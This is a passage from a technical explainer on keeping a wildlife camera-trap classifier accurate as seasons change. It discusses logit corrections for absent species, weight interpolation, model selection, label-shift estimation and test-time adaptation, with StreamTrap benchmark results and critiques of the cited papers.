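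Mai and colleagues measured this trade-off using the best constant they could find on the test data. On Office-Home, accuracy on the absent classes rose from 22.4% to 66.9%, while accuracy on the trained classes fell from 88.3% to 79.1%. On VTAB, accuracy rose from 39.1% to 62.8% on the absent classes and fell from 86.4% to 75.6% on the trained ones. Overall accuracy rose from 53.5% to 72.7% on Office-Home and from 62.8% to 69.3% on VTAB. Models fine-tuned on images of all the classes reached 82.1% and 80.6%, so the constant recovered only part of the accuracy that images of the absent classes would have added.

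A constant can't help the model tell one absent species from another, because it raises all their logits equally. It also does harm when a species in $A$ never appears. If no wildebeest appear in April, every "wildebeest" label the model assigns that month is wrong, and a larger constant produces more of them.

The choice of $A$ therefore matters as much as the constant. Jeon and colleagues define $A$ as the classes that are absent or scarce in the current interval. If we apply this definition literally, a species that was common in March and missing in June belongs to $A$ in June, although the accumulated model has trained on its March pictures and may need no correction. A species with twelve images also gets the same constant as one with none, although the logit of the species with twelve has probably fallen less.

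An operator also can't simply copy a constant from someone else's program, because its effect depends on the scale of the logits. When the program applies the softmax directly to the logits, a constant of 2 multiplies the odds of leopard against impala by $e^2$, or about 7.4. If the program compares unscaled cosines instead, the same constant would make the model pick a class from $A$ for practically every picture, because two cosines can't differ by more than 2.

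### Moving the parameters back towards the original model

An update can do damage that varies from picture to picture, which adding a constant to a logit can't fully correct because the shift is the same on every picture. Weight interpolation applies to the whole update, replacing each parameter (or weight) with a weighted average of its values before and after fine-tuning.

Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2021), in *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models*, studied this method mainly with CLIP. Fine-tuning CLIP on ImageNet made it better at ImageNet's own test pictures but could make it worse at related collections, such as sketches of the same objects. With $\theta_0$ for the zero-shot parameters and $\theta_1$ for the fine-tuned ones, they used

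$$\theta(\alpha) = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_0 + \alpha\,\theta_1$$

On five such collections, accuracy rose by 4 to 6 points over earlier methods and by 1 to 9 points over the zero-shot model. Accuracy on ImageNet itself also rose by 1.6 points. The method worked better than stopping training early, and it helped even when training images were scarce. The paper recommends $\alpha = 0.5$ for users who have no special knowledge of their data.

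In one of their further tests, on iWildCam, the half-and-half model did 6.2 points better than the fine-tuned one when the location changed. This is encouraging for camera traps, but a new location is a different problem from a later month at the same location.

Averaging the parameters of two separately trained networks usually gives a network no better than an untrained one. But a zero-shot model and its fine-tuned version share a starting point, and Wortsman and colleagues found that accuracy stays high along the straight line between their parameters. They could explain this only in part. The case where only the class vectors change is simple, because averaging the parameters then gives the same logits as averaging the two models' logits.

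An invented example shows how the average can beat both models. Let $s$ be the share of the update that the operator keeps, and suppose the logits change in proportion to $s$, which is roughly true for small updates. On a leopard picture, the correct class leads its closest rival by 1.0 before the update and trails by 1.5 after it. On an infrared picture of an impala, the correct class trails by 0.5 before the update and leads by 2.0 after it. The leads are then

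$$\text{leopard: } 1.0 - 2.5s \qquad\qquad \text{impala: } -0.5 + 2.5s$$

Each of the original models gets one picture right. Any share between 0.2 and 0.4 gets both right, because it keeps enough of the update to correct the impala but too little to misclassify the leopard. But if the impala had started 1.5 behind and ended 1.0 ahead, the share $s$ would have to be above 0.6 to correct it, and no share would get both right. Interpolation shrinks the useful and harmful parts of an update together, so it helps only where the reduced useful part is still enough to correct the error.

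#### Two conventions for the mixing parameter

Jeon and colleagues write the same average the other way round. In their formula, $\alpha$ is the weight of the pre-trained model:

$$\theta(\alpha) = \alpha\,\theta_0 + (1-\alpha)\,\theta_1$$

A value of 0.3 therefore keeps 70% of the update in their convention and 30% in that of Wortsman and colleagues. The two conventions agree only at 0.5. An operator who copies a value from a paper should check whether the model at $\alpha = 0$ matches the zero-shot classifier or the fine-tuned model.

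With LoRA, the average takes a particularly simple form. Fine-tuning turns a weight matrix $W$ into $W + BA$ and leaves everything else as it was. In the convention of Jeon and colleagues, the interpolated matrix is

$$\alpha W + (1-\alpha)(W + BA) = W + (1-\alpha)BA$$

The two shares of $W$ add up to $W$, so the result is $W + (1-\alpha)BA$, where $BA$ is the learned update. The operator can try a new $\alpha$ without retraining or keeping a second copy of the encoder. The scaling has to apply to the product $BA$, because halving $B$ and $A$ separately would leave a quarter of the update.

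#### What later work found

Later results make 0.5 look less safe as a default. *Masked Images Are Counterfactual Samples for Robust Fine-tuning* (2023) combined interpolation with a different way of fine-tuning CLIP, and a middling $\alpha$ was no longer close to the best. The paper suggests that this kind of training may move the parameters out of the low-loss region that the pre-trained model shares with most ordinary fine-tuned models. So how well averaging works can depend on how the operator trained the model.

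How much post-processing can recover also depends on how good the original model is. *Benchmarking Low-Shot Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts* (2023) includes a test on Camelyon, a collection of microscope images that a classifier sorts into tumour and normal tissue. The original zero-shot model scored 50.5% on familiar data and 51.6% on shifted data, about the same as guessing, so there was little general knowledge to recover from it. BioCLIP 2 is a much better model to go back to at most cameras, though the case for doing so is weaker where it scores 56% than where it scores 90%.

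Interpolation is an especially poor remedy for absent classes. Mai and colleagues report that when Tu and colleagues tried it, it did not preserve enough accuracy on those classes. The example above suggests why. If a full update lowers a leopard's logit by 4.5 relative to impala, keeping 40% of the update still lowers it by about 1.8. Interpolation can remove the bias completely only by discarding the whole update, whereas adding a constant to the absent classes' logits can remove the bias and keep the rest of the update.

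### Choosing among earlier models

An operator who trains an accumulated model at the end of every interval has $j$ models after $j$ intervals. The obvious choice for the next interval is the newest, which has seen the most data. Interval model selection instead uses the model with the highest accuracy on the next interval:

$$k_j = \arg\max_{1 \le k \le j} \text{BA}(\theta_k,\, T_{j+1})$$

Nobody could apply the formula in time, because it needs labels for $T_{j+1}$. Jeon and colleagues offer it as a diagnostic of how much a good way of choosing could gain.

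One reason an old model might outperform a newer one is that seasons return. Suppose a camera starts in January, and the rains last until the end of April. The April model has trained only on pictures of green grass and the species that come with the rain. By the end of December, the newest model has trained on four wet months and eight dry ones. When the rains return, the December model may mistake a blurred animal for a species that appears only in the dry season, which the April model is less likely to do. But the December model has trained on more pictures, so the April model won't always be better.

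The operator can choose only among saved models that have each trained on everything from the first interval up to some later one. At this camera, every model trained on the dry season has therefore also trained on the rains. Models trained on one season each would be a better match when the dry season returns, but they would have fewer pictures to learn from. The StreamTrap test didn't include such models.

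An old model can also do best for reasons unrelated to seasons. A month of badly exposed pictures may have made the newer models worse, or the older model may have been lucky in training or on the test. An old model's better performance in some interval is therefore weak evidence that earlier conditions have returned.

Storage isn't much of an obstacle if the operator uses LoRA. For the encoder described earlier, twenty saved updates would take up roughly a tenth as much space as the encoder.

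### Results at 50 cameras

Jeon and colleagues applied each method separately to accumulated models trained with the improved recipe. The table shows each method's average balanced accuracy and how much of the gap between the unprocessed model and the oracle it closed.

| Method | Balanced accuracy (%) | Gain (points) | Share of gap closed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No post-processing | 79.8 | – | – |
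| Logit correction | 83.7 | 3.9 | 54 |
| Weight interpolation | 83.2 | 3.4 | 47 |
| Model selection | 86.1 | 6.3 | 88 |
| Best method at each camera | 86.7 | 6.9 | 96 |
| Oracle model | 87.0 | 7.2 | 100 |

The caption of their table gives the oracle's accuracy as 87.6%, but the remaining gaps they list fit 87.0%, apart from rounding. If the oracle's accuracy were 87.6%, the best method at each camera would close 88% of the gap instead of 96%.

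Picking the best method for each camera gains only 0.6 points over model selection alone, so model selection must have been the best method, or close to it, at most cameras. It isn't necessarily the most promising method for an operator, because it relies on future labels, perhaps more heavily than the other methods do.

### Why these figures are upper bounds

Jeon and colleagues chose the settings that gave the highest accuracy on the future pictures, and they describe the results as an optimistic upper bound. With this method, the best result can't be below the unprocessed model's score as long as the options include one that leaves the model unchanged. A constant of zero does this, as does an interpolation that keeps the whole update, and the newest model is always available for selection.

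The same reasoning applies to the finding that, at cameras where the improved recipe did worse than the zero-shot classifier, at least one of the methods made up the difference. Interpolation gives back the zero-shot classifier when it keeps none of the update. If that setting was among those tried, this result was guaranteed, even though the right setting may be hard to choose in practice.

An operator who must set the constant before the pictures arrive has no such protection and may end up below 79.8%. Jeon and colleagues still recommend adding post-processing to the improved recipe as a first thing to try. But their project page lists choosing settings without future data as an open problem, which makes the recommendation hard to follow until someone solves it.

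#### Picking the best of many

Luck adds to the scores as well. Suppose an operator has ten models, and each has a true accuracy of 80%, meaning that it would get 80% of an endless supply of pictures right. The test set has 20 pictures. The chance that a given model gets at least 18 of them right is

$$190 \cdot 0.8^{18} \cdot 0.2^2 + 20 \cdot 0.8^{19} \cdot 0.2 + 0.8^{20} \approx 0.206$$

If the models make their mistakes independently, the chance that at least one of the ten scores that high is $1 - 0.794^{10}$, or about 90%. On average, the best of the ten scores about 93%. An operator who selected that model would report a gain of 13 points over a typical one, but the model would still be right on only 80% of new pictures, like the others.

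A larger test set reduces the effect but doesn't remove it. With 100 pictures, the best of the ten would still score about 86% on average. That 6-point gain comes from luck alone and is about as large as the gain from model selection at the 50 cameras.

Despite the similarity, some of the gain may be real. Successive accumulated models share most of their training pictures and will often make the same mistakes, which leaves less room for one to come out ahead by luck. Selection can also find real differences between the models. However, because frames come in bursts, a test set of 100 may hold only as much information as 20 or 30 independent frames. The published averages don't show how much of the 6.3 points would remain on new pictures.

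The three methods probably benefit from luck to different degrees. At a camera with 20 intervals, model selection makes a choice in each of 19 rounds, and by the last round it has 19 models to choose from. A constant or mixing parameter that is fixed for the whole camera gives far fewer opportunities to fit chance results. Jeon and colleagues don't state whether they chose these settings once per camera or once per interval. If they chose them once per camera, some of model selection's lead over the other two methods comes from making more choices using the correct labels.

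The comparison with the oracle is also uneven, because the best method at each camera was chosen by its test score and the oracle wasn't. We therefore can't use the 0.3-point gap between them to judge how much of the problem of change over time remains.

Researchers could remove most of the luck by dividing each future test set in two, keeping each burst of pictures within one half. They would choose the model or setting on one half and score it on the other, then swap the halves. This would still require future labels, so it wouldn't give the accuracy an operator can expect. But it would show whether the April model is better when the rains return or only happened to suit a few pictures. The halves would be small, so researchers would need to average the results over many cameras.

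#### Which cameras were in the test

Jeon and colleagues sampled the 50 cameras from the 474, out of 546 in StreamTrap, where the oracle model trained with the improved recipe beats the zero-shot classifier. They chose cameras to cover a range of gaps between the two models, so the averages don't describe the whole benchmark or a random part of it.

Leaving out the other 72 cameras makes local training look more useful than it is across the benchmark. The effect on the gains from post-processing is less clear. Interpolating the parameters back towards BioCLIP 2 might help more than usual at cameras where even the oracle performs worse than BioCLIP 2, so including such cameras could have raised the average gain from interpolation.

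The results for the 50 cameras also lack a zero-shot average, so we can't tell how much 79.8%, or even 83.7%, improves on using BioCLIP 2 as is, which is an operator's easiest option.

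## Can the corrections be set without labels from the future?

An operator has to choose the constant for a logit correction before anyone has labelled the next interval's pictures. The operator can estimate it from the labelled pictures already in the archive or from the new, unlabelled ones. In tests by Mai and colleagues, a simple estimate from the training pictures achieved 60% to 72% of the accuracy gain possible with the best constant. Estimates from new pictures can work well when only the mix of species changes, but they can do harm when the background changes too.

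### Which mix of species should the correction aim for?

Suppose next month's data has 900 impala pictures and 100 leopard pictures. In 45 of the impala pictures (5%) and 20 of the leopard pictures (20%), the animal appears as the same brown blur. The classifier gets every other picture right, but it has to give all 65 blurs the same label.

| Label for the blurs | Impala right (%) | Leopards right (%) | Ordinary accuracy (%) | Balanced accuracy (%) |
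|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impala | 100 | 80 | 98.0 | 90.0 |
| Leopard | 95 | 100 | 95.5 | 97.5 |

The two measures therefore require different corrections. A leopard picture is four times as likely as an impala picture to be a blur. Balanced accuracy doesn't depend on how common each species is, so it is higher when blurs are labelled leopard. Ordinary accuracy is higher when they are labelled impala, because there are nine impala for every leopard, which outweighs the factor of four.

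As before, $\pi_c$ is the share of class $c$ in the training data. Write $q_c$ for its share in the mix that the operator is aiming for. If a model trained with cross-entropy fits its data well, the corrected logit is

$$\eta_c(x) - \log \pi_c + \log q_c$$

The second term removes the effect of the training mix, and the third adds the effect of the target mix. If every class should count equally, $\log q_c$ is the same for all classes and can be dropped. If the operator wants ordinary accuracy and expects next month's mix to match the training mix, the two terms cancel and the model needs no correction.

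Balanced Softmax already removes the effect of the training mix from the model's scores, so the operator should add only $\log q_c$. After training on 900 impala and 100 leopards, subtracting $\log \pi_c$ again would give leopards a ninefold advantage, and the model would choose "leopard" even for a picture that fits an impala eight times as well. The survey *Deep Long-Tailed Learning* (2021) advises using only one such adjustment.

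Published corrections differ in their target. *Long-tailed Visual Recognition via Gaussian Clouded Logit Adjustment* (2023) contrasts a correction for balanced error with LADE, which corrects towards the test set's own class frequencies. LADE seems closer to what an operator who checks labels by hand would want, but *Deep Long-Tailed Learning* notes that those frequencies are usually unavailable.

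StreamTrap measures balanced accuracy, which gives every species in the test equal weight. In theory, an operator who cares about this measure can therefore choose the best correction by knowing which species will appear next month, without forecasting how common each will be. Removing species that won't appear from the list of possible answers can only help. This is harder in practice because species absent from the training data have no count to base a correction on, and animals may look different next month.

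To set the corrections for ordinary accuracy, the operator needs a forecast of the class mix, and the obvious one is the mix from the same month last year. That forecast will be wrong if the migration comes three weeks late, so it seems safer to average last year's shares with the site's overall shares.

### Correcting by the log of the class frequencies

Menon, Jayasumana and colleagues (2020), in *Long-tail learning via logit adjustment*, studied corrections based on class frequencies, made either in the training loss or after training. The version for after training is

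$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_c \left(\eta_c(x) - \tau \log \pi_c\right)$$

With $\tau = 1$ this is the correction for equal weights, and with $\tau = 0$ it does nothing. *Solutions for Fine-grained and Long-tailed Snake Species Recognition in SnakeCLEF 2022* (2022) applies it to a collection with 6,472 images of the most common species and five images of the rarest. At $\tau = 1$, the correction raises the rarest species' logit by about 7.2 relative to the most common one's, which multiplies its odds against that species by nearly 1,300.

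That competition used a third possible target, the macro F1, which weights recall (the share of a species' images that the model finds) and precision (the share of its labels for that species that are right) equally. With a large correction, the model finds more of the rare snakes but also gives their names to many common ones, and these errors lower the score. An operator who wants to count leopards has the same problem and might do better with a $\tau$ below 1, chosen on past pictures.

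The formula doesn't work for a class that is absent from the training set. The class's share is zero, so the correction is infinite and the model would give that label to every picture. Replacing the zero with a small number makes the correction finite but arbitrary. In a training set of 1,000 pictures, assuming there was one leopard gives a correction of 6.9 logits, and assuming a tenth of a leopard gives 9.2. The true drop in the leopard logit depends on how long training lasted and how similar leopards are to the animals in the training set, neither of which can be worked out from a count of zero.

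Even for classes with images, the formula relies on the model's probabilities being right. According to *Balanced Product of Calibrated Experts for Long-Tailed Recognition* (2022), an unbiased result requires at least perfect confidence calibration on the training distribution, which means that when the model gives a label a probability of 70%, the label should be correct for 70% of those pictures. Suppose an overconfident model's logits are all twice as large as they should be. With nine impala per leopard, the bias in its logits is then 4.4 instead of 2.2, and the formula removes only half of it. An operator can reduce this error by first dividing all the logits by a number chosen on held-out past pictures.

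*Prior2Posterior* (2024) replaces the counted frequencies with the average probability that the model gives to each class. Adding this to six existing methods raised their results by 0.2 to 1.5 points on ImageNet-LT, an imbalanced version of ImageNet. On iNaturalist 2018, a large collection of plant and animal photographs, the gain was 0.4 to 1.7 points, also for six methods. These gains are small, but the approach has an advantage for cameras because a trained model gives an absent class a low average probability, not zero, so the correction stays finite. The correction may still be the wrong size, since long training can push that average down almost without limit.

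Shi and colleagues also did the derivation without assuming that a class looks the same in training and in use. Bayes' rule then gives an extra factor for each class, the ratio of $P(x \mid c)$ in the new data to $P(x \mid c)$ in the training data. This factor varies from picture to picture and cannot be calculated from counts.

### Estimating the constant for absent classes

Mai and colleagues designed two ways to set the constant $\gamma$ for absent classes from the training pictures alone. One, the average logit gap, needs no further training. It starts from the observation that a pre-trained model gives wrong answers similar logits on average, whichever group the wrong class belongs to. After fine-tuning, the wrong answers among the trained classes have higher logits than the absent classes, and the method takes the difference as the bias to undo:

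1. For each training picture, average the logits of the trained classes, leaving out the correct one.
2. Average the logits of the absent classes on the same picture.
3. Subtract the second average from the first.
4. Average the differences over all the training pictures. The result is $\gamma$.

Suppose a picture of an impala has logits of 6 for impala, 3 for zebra and 2 for gazelle, the three trained classes, and 1 for leopard and 0 for hyena, the two absent classes. The trained classes other than impala average 2.5 and the absent classes average 0.5, so this picture contributes a gap of 2.

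Anyone who programs this should note that the formula printed in the paper divides the first sum by the number of all trained classes, including the correct one, although the text describes a plain average over the wrong ones. In the example, the printed version gives 1.17 instead of 2. Adding 10 to every logit, which changes no predicted label, would turn the 1.17 into −2.17 but leave the 2 unchanged, so the plain average must be the intended version. The difference is usually small with hundreds of classes, but not with the eight species of a typical camera.

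Pseudo-cross-validation, the other method, imitates the problem with classes that do have labels:

1. Set aside some of the training pictures for validation.
2. Divide the classes in the remaining pictures into two groups, and pretend that one group is absent.
3. Fine-tune the pre-trained model on the other group only.
4. On the validation pictures, find the constant that makes accuracy on the two groups about equal.
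5. Repeat this for three different divisions, and apply the resulting constant to the model trained on all the pictures.

The table compares both methods with the best constant, which Mai and colleagues chose using the test data. Each cell gives the overall percentage accuracy, with the percentages for the trained and absent classes in brackets.

| Benchmark | Pre-trained | Fine-tuned, no correction | Average logit gap | Pseudo-cross-validation | Best constant |
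|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-R and ImageNet-S | 23.6 (23.5 / 23.8) | 43.3 (81.3 / 3.5) | 55.9 (80.3 / 30.5) | 57.1 (60.1 / 54.0) | 60.8 (73.6 / 47.6) |
| VTAB | 58.3 (59.3 / 57.4) | 62.8 (86.4 / 39.1) | 66.8 (85.3 / 48.2) | 57.4 (47.1 / 67.8) | 69.3 (75.6 / 62.8) |
| Office-Home | 63.8 (61.8 / 65.5) | 53.5 (88.3 / 22.4) | 65.0 (87.7 / 44.9) | 72.2 (82.3 / 63.1) | 72.7 (79.1 / 66.9) |

The average logit gap is too small in every case. Using it lowers accuracy on the trained classes by about a point and leaves accuracy on the absent classes 14 to 22 points below what the best constant achieves. In these averages, though, it still beats both the pre-trained and the fine-tuned model on all three benchmarks.

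Pseudo-cross-validation comes within half a point of the best constant on Office-Home, but on VTAB it leaves the model worse than with no correction, and slightly worse than CLIP before any fine-tuning. The method aims for equal accuracy on present and absent classes, yet on VTAB the absent classes end up 21 points ahead, so the constant that suited the pretend division was much too large for the real one. VTAB is also the benchmark that starts from an image-text model, as StreamTrap does. On this evidence, an operator would do better to start with the average logit gap.

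Mai and colleagues scaled all the class vectors to the same length, a third correction that needs no labels. During fine-tuning, the vectors of the trained classes grow longer than those of the absent ones, which raises the trained classes' logits. The scaling raised accuracy on absent classes from 22.4% to 29.8% on Office-Home, but only from 3.5% to 3.8% on the ImageNet variants, so most of the bias must lie in the directions of the vectors and features. This correction would change nothing if the class vectors came from a text encoder and stayed fixed at length 1.

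#### Problems at a real camera

The benchmarks leave out a random half of the classes, but the species missing at a camera are often unlike those present. If the training pictures show only antelope, other antelope species will get higher logits on an impala picture than a porcupine would, even before fine-tuning. The average logit gap would include this natural difference, so using it as the correction would overcorrect. Subtracting the zero-shot classifier's gap, computed on the same pictures with the same scale factor, could fix this. The training pictures may also be 90% impala, so the average would mostly describe impala pictures. Averaging within each species first would solve that.

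Pseudo-cross-validation has problems sooner, because two of the eight species supply most of the pictures. Pretending that impala are absent removes most of the training set, while doing the same for a rare species leaves perhaps five validation pictures of it for setting the constant.

An operator with a long archive can set the corrections more directly by replaying the past. Suppose wildebeest first appeared in April. The March model had never trained on local pictures of them, and April's pictures now have labels, so the operator can test which constant would have worked best for the March model in April. That constant is a reasonable starting point for species that are still absent in May. The same method works for the mixing parameter in weight interpolation. Replay needs no future labels and relies on species that really were absent from the local training data, but it assumes that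 the next change will resemble earlier ones. A camera with six intervals also has very few rounds to replay.

### Estimating species frequencies from unlabelled pictures

If the operator classifies a whole month's pictures at once, all of them are available before the first label is needed. Their mix of species is unknown, but the classifier's outputs contain information about it. (A camera that has to send an alert within seconds can't wait for the month to end.)

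Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker (2002), in *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities*, estimate the new frequencies with the EM (expectation-maximisation) algorithm, which repeats two steps. One corrects each picture's probabilities for the current estimate $q$ of the new frequencies, and the other replaces $q$ with the average of the corrected probabilities over all $n$ new pictures:

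$$p_{i,c} = \frac{(q_c/\pi_c)\,p_c(x_i)}{\sum_k (q_k/\pi_k)\,p_k(x_i)} \qquad\qquad q_c \leftarrow \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} p_{i,c}$$

Suppose a model trained on equal numbers of impala and zebra gives impala a probability of 80% on 60 new pictures and 20% on another 40. These probabilities average 56%, but that average still reflects the equal mix in training. Correcting the probabilities for a 56% share of impala and averaging again gives 60%. The next round gives 62%, and the estimate eventually settles at 67%. This estimate is correct if the model's probabilities were correct for the training mix.

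Saerens and colleagues report that, in their experiments, the adjusted outputs were always more accurate than the original ones when the frequencies had changed. They used data where the assumptions could hold and a small neural network of the time.

The method has both weaknesses of the log-frequency correction. The ratio $q_c/\pi_c$ is undefined for an absent class, because $\pi_c$ is zero. The method also needs calibrated probabilities. If the same model were overconfident and gave 99% and 1% instead of 80% and 20%, the estimate would settle at 60% rather than 67%.

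Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, avoid the need for calibration by using the classifier's errors. Their method needs the confusion matrix, a table of how often the classifier gives each answer for each true class, which the operator can measure on held-out labelled pictures from the past. Say the classifier answers "A" for 90% of class-A images and for 30% of class-B images. If a share $q$ of the new images belongs to class A, the share of "A" answers should be

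$$0.9\,q + 0.3\,(1-q) = 0.3 + 0.6\,q$$

If 60% of the answers are "A", then $q$ is 0.5. The operator can work out the mix even though the classifier gets many images wrong, because its error rates are known. The same calculation works for more classes, with one equation per class. It fails if the equations have no unique solution, for example when there are two classes and the classifier answers "A" equally often for both. Lipton and colleagues prove that the estimate approaches the true frequencies as data accumulate, even with a biased or inaccurate classifier, as long as each class looks the same as before.

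A month of camera data leaves considerable chance error, and dividing by 0.6 magnifies any error in the share of answers. The estimate of 50% has a standard error of about 6 points if the 200 pictures are independent, but about 18 points if they are really 20 bursts of ten near-identical frames. Rare species make this worse, because ten held-out leopards are too few to measure error rates well, and error rates can't be measured at all for an absent species.

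### What a new background does to the estimate

Now let the rains come. Tall grass hides part of the animals, and the classifier answers "A" for 50% of class-B images instead of 30%. The true shares are still equal. The share of "A" answers becomes

$$0.9 \times 0.5 + 0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.7$$

The operator, still using the old confusion matrix, solves $0.3 + 0.6\,q = 0.7$ and concludes that 67% of the images show class A. The operator can't detect the mistake from the unlabelled answers, because a real increase in class A from 50% to 67% would have produced the same 70%.

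With an estimated mix of two to one in favor of class A, the correction then raises the logit of A by about 0.7 relative to class B. The classifier was already mistaking too many B images for A, and it will now mistake more of them. EM can fail in the same way because it also assumes that $P(x \mid y)$ stays fixed.

Seasonal change breaks this assumption because the rain that brings the wildebeest also grows the grass, so animal frequencies and backgrounds change together. The methods are least reliable in such cases and most reliable when animals come and go in front of an unchanging scene, such as a rocky waterhole.

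A small labelled sample avoids the problem. In the example, 200 unlabelled pictures gave a standard error of about 6 points. Labelling 75 independent pictures chosen at random from the new month would give the same precision without assuming anything about how the animals look. The sample would also show whether the error rates had changed. For most operators, an hour of labelling would probably help more than a more refined estimator.

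### Updating the estimate as pictures arrive

An online version of these methods keeps a running estimate of the frequencies and adjusts it with each new batch. A simple rule moves the old estimate part of the way towards the newest one:

$$q_{\text{new}} = (1-\rho)\,q_{\text{old}} + \rho\,\hat{q}_{\text{batch}}$$

Suppose wildebeest jump from 5% to 60% of the pictures overnight, and $\rho$ is 0.1 with one batch a day. After a week the running estimate is 34%, and it takes 22 days to pass 54%. With $\rho = 0.5$ it reaches 53% in three days, but a single herd resting in front of the camera for an afternoon can distort it. No value suits both a sudden migration and a quiet month. An operator could choose $\rho$ by replaying the labelled archive, as with the constant.

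The running estimate should come from the classifier's uncorrected outputs. If the program treats corrected labels as true and uses them to update the estimate, an early error can reinforce itself. For example, a few images mislabeled as wildebeest raise the estimated share of wildebeest, which raises the wildebeest logit and causes more images to be mislabeled as wildebeest.

A running estimate helps balanced accuracy mainly by showing which species have left the area and can be dropped. But if a dropped species is merely rare, the classifier would mislabel every picture of it.

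### Frequency bias in the pre-trained model

The corrections so far account only for bias from the local training data. The pre-trained model is also biased, because its own training data contained far more pictures of some species than of others. By the same argument from Bayes' rule, its logits will tend to favour the species that were common in that data. Fine-tuning on a few thousand local pictures may not remove this bias, and for a species absent from the local data, the model's only information about frequency comes from pre-training.

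An operator can't count the classes in the pre-training data, which are often private and have no fixed list of labels. *Generalized Logit Adjustment* (Zhu and colleagues, 2023) therefore estimates the bias from the model's behaviour. An extended version of the work expresses the bias as a function of the average probability the model gives each class. For example, if the operator has equal numbers of labelled pictures of four species, an unbiased model should give each species about 25% on average. An average of 15% for leopards would suggest a bias against them, though it could also mean that leopard pictures are harder to recognise.

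Zhu and colleagues estimated a bias with one version of CLIP, ViT-B/32, and used the estimate to raise the accuracy of another, ViT-B/16, by 1.1% on ImageNet. The gain is modest, but an estimate that works for both models suggests that much of the bias comes from the data. It might therefore be possible to estimate BioCLIP 2's bias once, from labelled pictures at many camera sites, and reuse the estimate at a new site that has no labels yet. The estimate for leopards would be the same wherever leopards are on the list, so it would not include any bias that the local background adds.

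### Changing the parameters on unlabelled pictures

Test-time adaptation goes further than correcting the logits and updates the model's parameters on new, unlabelled pictures. In principle this could deal with tall grass, which no set of frequencies can. Without labels, though, training needs another quantity to minimise. *On-target Adaptation* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2021) uses a loss with two parts. The first is small when the model is confident about each picture, but on its own it could be minimised by calling every picture an impala with full confidence. The second prevents this by penalising the model when its average prediction is far from equal shares for all classes.

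Equal shares are a poor target for a camera. Take 90 impala and ten leopards, and a model that labels all 100 correctly with full confidence. The first part of its loss is zero. The second is

$$0.9 \ln\frac{0.9}{0.5} + 0.1 \ln\frac{0.1}{0.5} \approx 0.37$$

plus a constant that is the same for every model. A second model that confidently calls 40 of the impala leopards has equal shares, so both parts are zero. The loss is lower for the model with 40 mistakes, and training would move the first model towards the second. How far it would go depends on the learning rate and on how easily the features let impala and leopards blend.

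The approach can help a lot on benchmarks without such extreme imbalance. With a ResNet-50, test-time adaptation alone raised accuracy from 27.6% to 35.6% on ImageNet sketches, from 51.7% to 53.8% on Office-Home, and from 21.8% to 31.4% on VisDA-C, where a model trained on synthetic images is tested on real ones. Wang and colleagues then trained a new, smaller network on the unlabelled target images, using the adapted model's predictions as labels, and it reached 49.9% on VisDA-C.

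Accuracy can still fall for individual classes. On VisDA-C, the full procedure reached an average per-class accuracy of 50.9%, compared with 32.8% for TENT, an earlier test-time method. It did better than TENT on 11 of the 12 classes, but its accuracy on knives was only 12.9%, compared with TENT's 25.3%. An operator without labels could not have detected this drop, which at a wildlife camera might affect a class such as leopards.

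For imbalanced data, Wang and colleagues also propose learning the class shares from the unlabelled images, and they report a further improvement on long-tailed benchmarks. This removes the assumption of equal shares, but it again becomes hard to tell a new mix of classes from a new background. The results are also weak evidence about BioCLIP 2, because they are five years old and come from ResNets, not image-text models. BioCLIP 2 also starts from a much higher accuracy, so it could lose more.

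### What StreamTrap has and hasn't tested

Jeon and colleagues tested one of these corrections, Balanced Softmax, under conditions that an operator could reproduce. It builds the log-frequency correction into training and uses only past counts. They used future labels to choose the constants for the logit correction applied after training. They didn't test the average logit gap, pseudo-cross-validation, either estimator of species frequencies, or test-time adaptation.

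The average logit gap would be the easiest to add, since it needs only the saved models and their logits on the training pictures. At the 50 cameras, the best constants raised balanced accuracy by 3.9 points. If the average logit gap recovered 60% of that, as it did on Office-Home, it would add about 2.3 points. This is a rough guess, because Mai and colleagues tested the method on models trained with plain cross-entropy on random halves of the classes, with no change over time.

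Methods that use unlabelled pictures need a more careful test. StreamTrap's test parts contain roughly equal numbers of each species, so a loss that pushes predictions towards equal shares would score better on them than at a real camera. Researchers should let such a method adapt to the next interval's pictures in their natural mix, without the labels, and use the balanced test part only for scoring.

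## How can an operator decide whether and when to update?

Even with better training and later corrections, an operator still has to decide whether to use the updated model. The operator faces this decision at a new site, before anyone has labelled a picture, and again after every interval. Jeon and colleagues tried simple rules for both situations, and none was reliable enough to act on. Once some labels exist, the operator can do better by running the original and updated models side by side.

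### Is the original model good enough at a new site?

BioCLIP 2's zero-shot accuracy varies so much between cameras that the benchmark average is a poor guide to any one of them. At a new camera the operator has pictures but no labels, so the obvious thing to look at is how confident the classifier is. Jeon and colleagues use the maximum softmax probability, which is the probability that the classifier gives to its own answer:

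$$s(x) = \max_c \frac{\exp(\eta_c(x)/\tau)}{\sum_k \exp(\eta_k(x)/\tau)}$$

$\tau$ is a fixed number that sets how strongly differences between logits affect the probabilities. If a camera's pictures resemble those in the pre-training data, the classifier should be more confident and more accurate. Jeon and colleagues averaged the score over each camera's test pictures and compared the average with zero-shot accuracy. They found a moderate correlation, but many cameras were far from the general pattern. They concluded that confidence alone isn't enough to predict whether the original model will be good enough.

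Their project page calls the correlation weak but gives it as 0.907, which would be strong by usual standards. The paper's description is safer to follow. Even a correlation of 0.907 would leave large errors at individual cameras. If accuracy varies between cameras with a standard deviation of 10 points, a straight-line prediction would have a typical error of about 4 points. With a prediction of 80%, the actual accuracy could easily be 72% or 88%.

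Average confidence may also be less useful to an operator than it is on the benchmark. StreamTrap's test pictures are class-balanced, while the unlabelled pictures from a new camera might be 90% impala, so their average confidence would be a poor guide to how well the model recognises leopards. The lowest possible score also depends on the length of the species list. It is 33% with three candidates and 5% with twenty, so scores from cameras with lists of different lengths aren't directly comparable.

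### Why confidence can mislead

Confidence is a good guide to accuracy only if the classifier is calibrated, so that a confidence of 80% means it is right 80% of the time. The usual measure of how far it falls short is the expected calibration error (ECE). One sorts the predictions into $M$ bins by confidence, compares accuracy with average confidence in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its number of pictures:

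$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\left|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\right|$$

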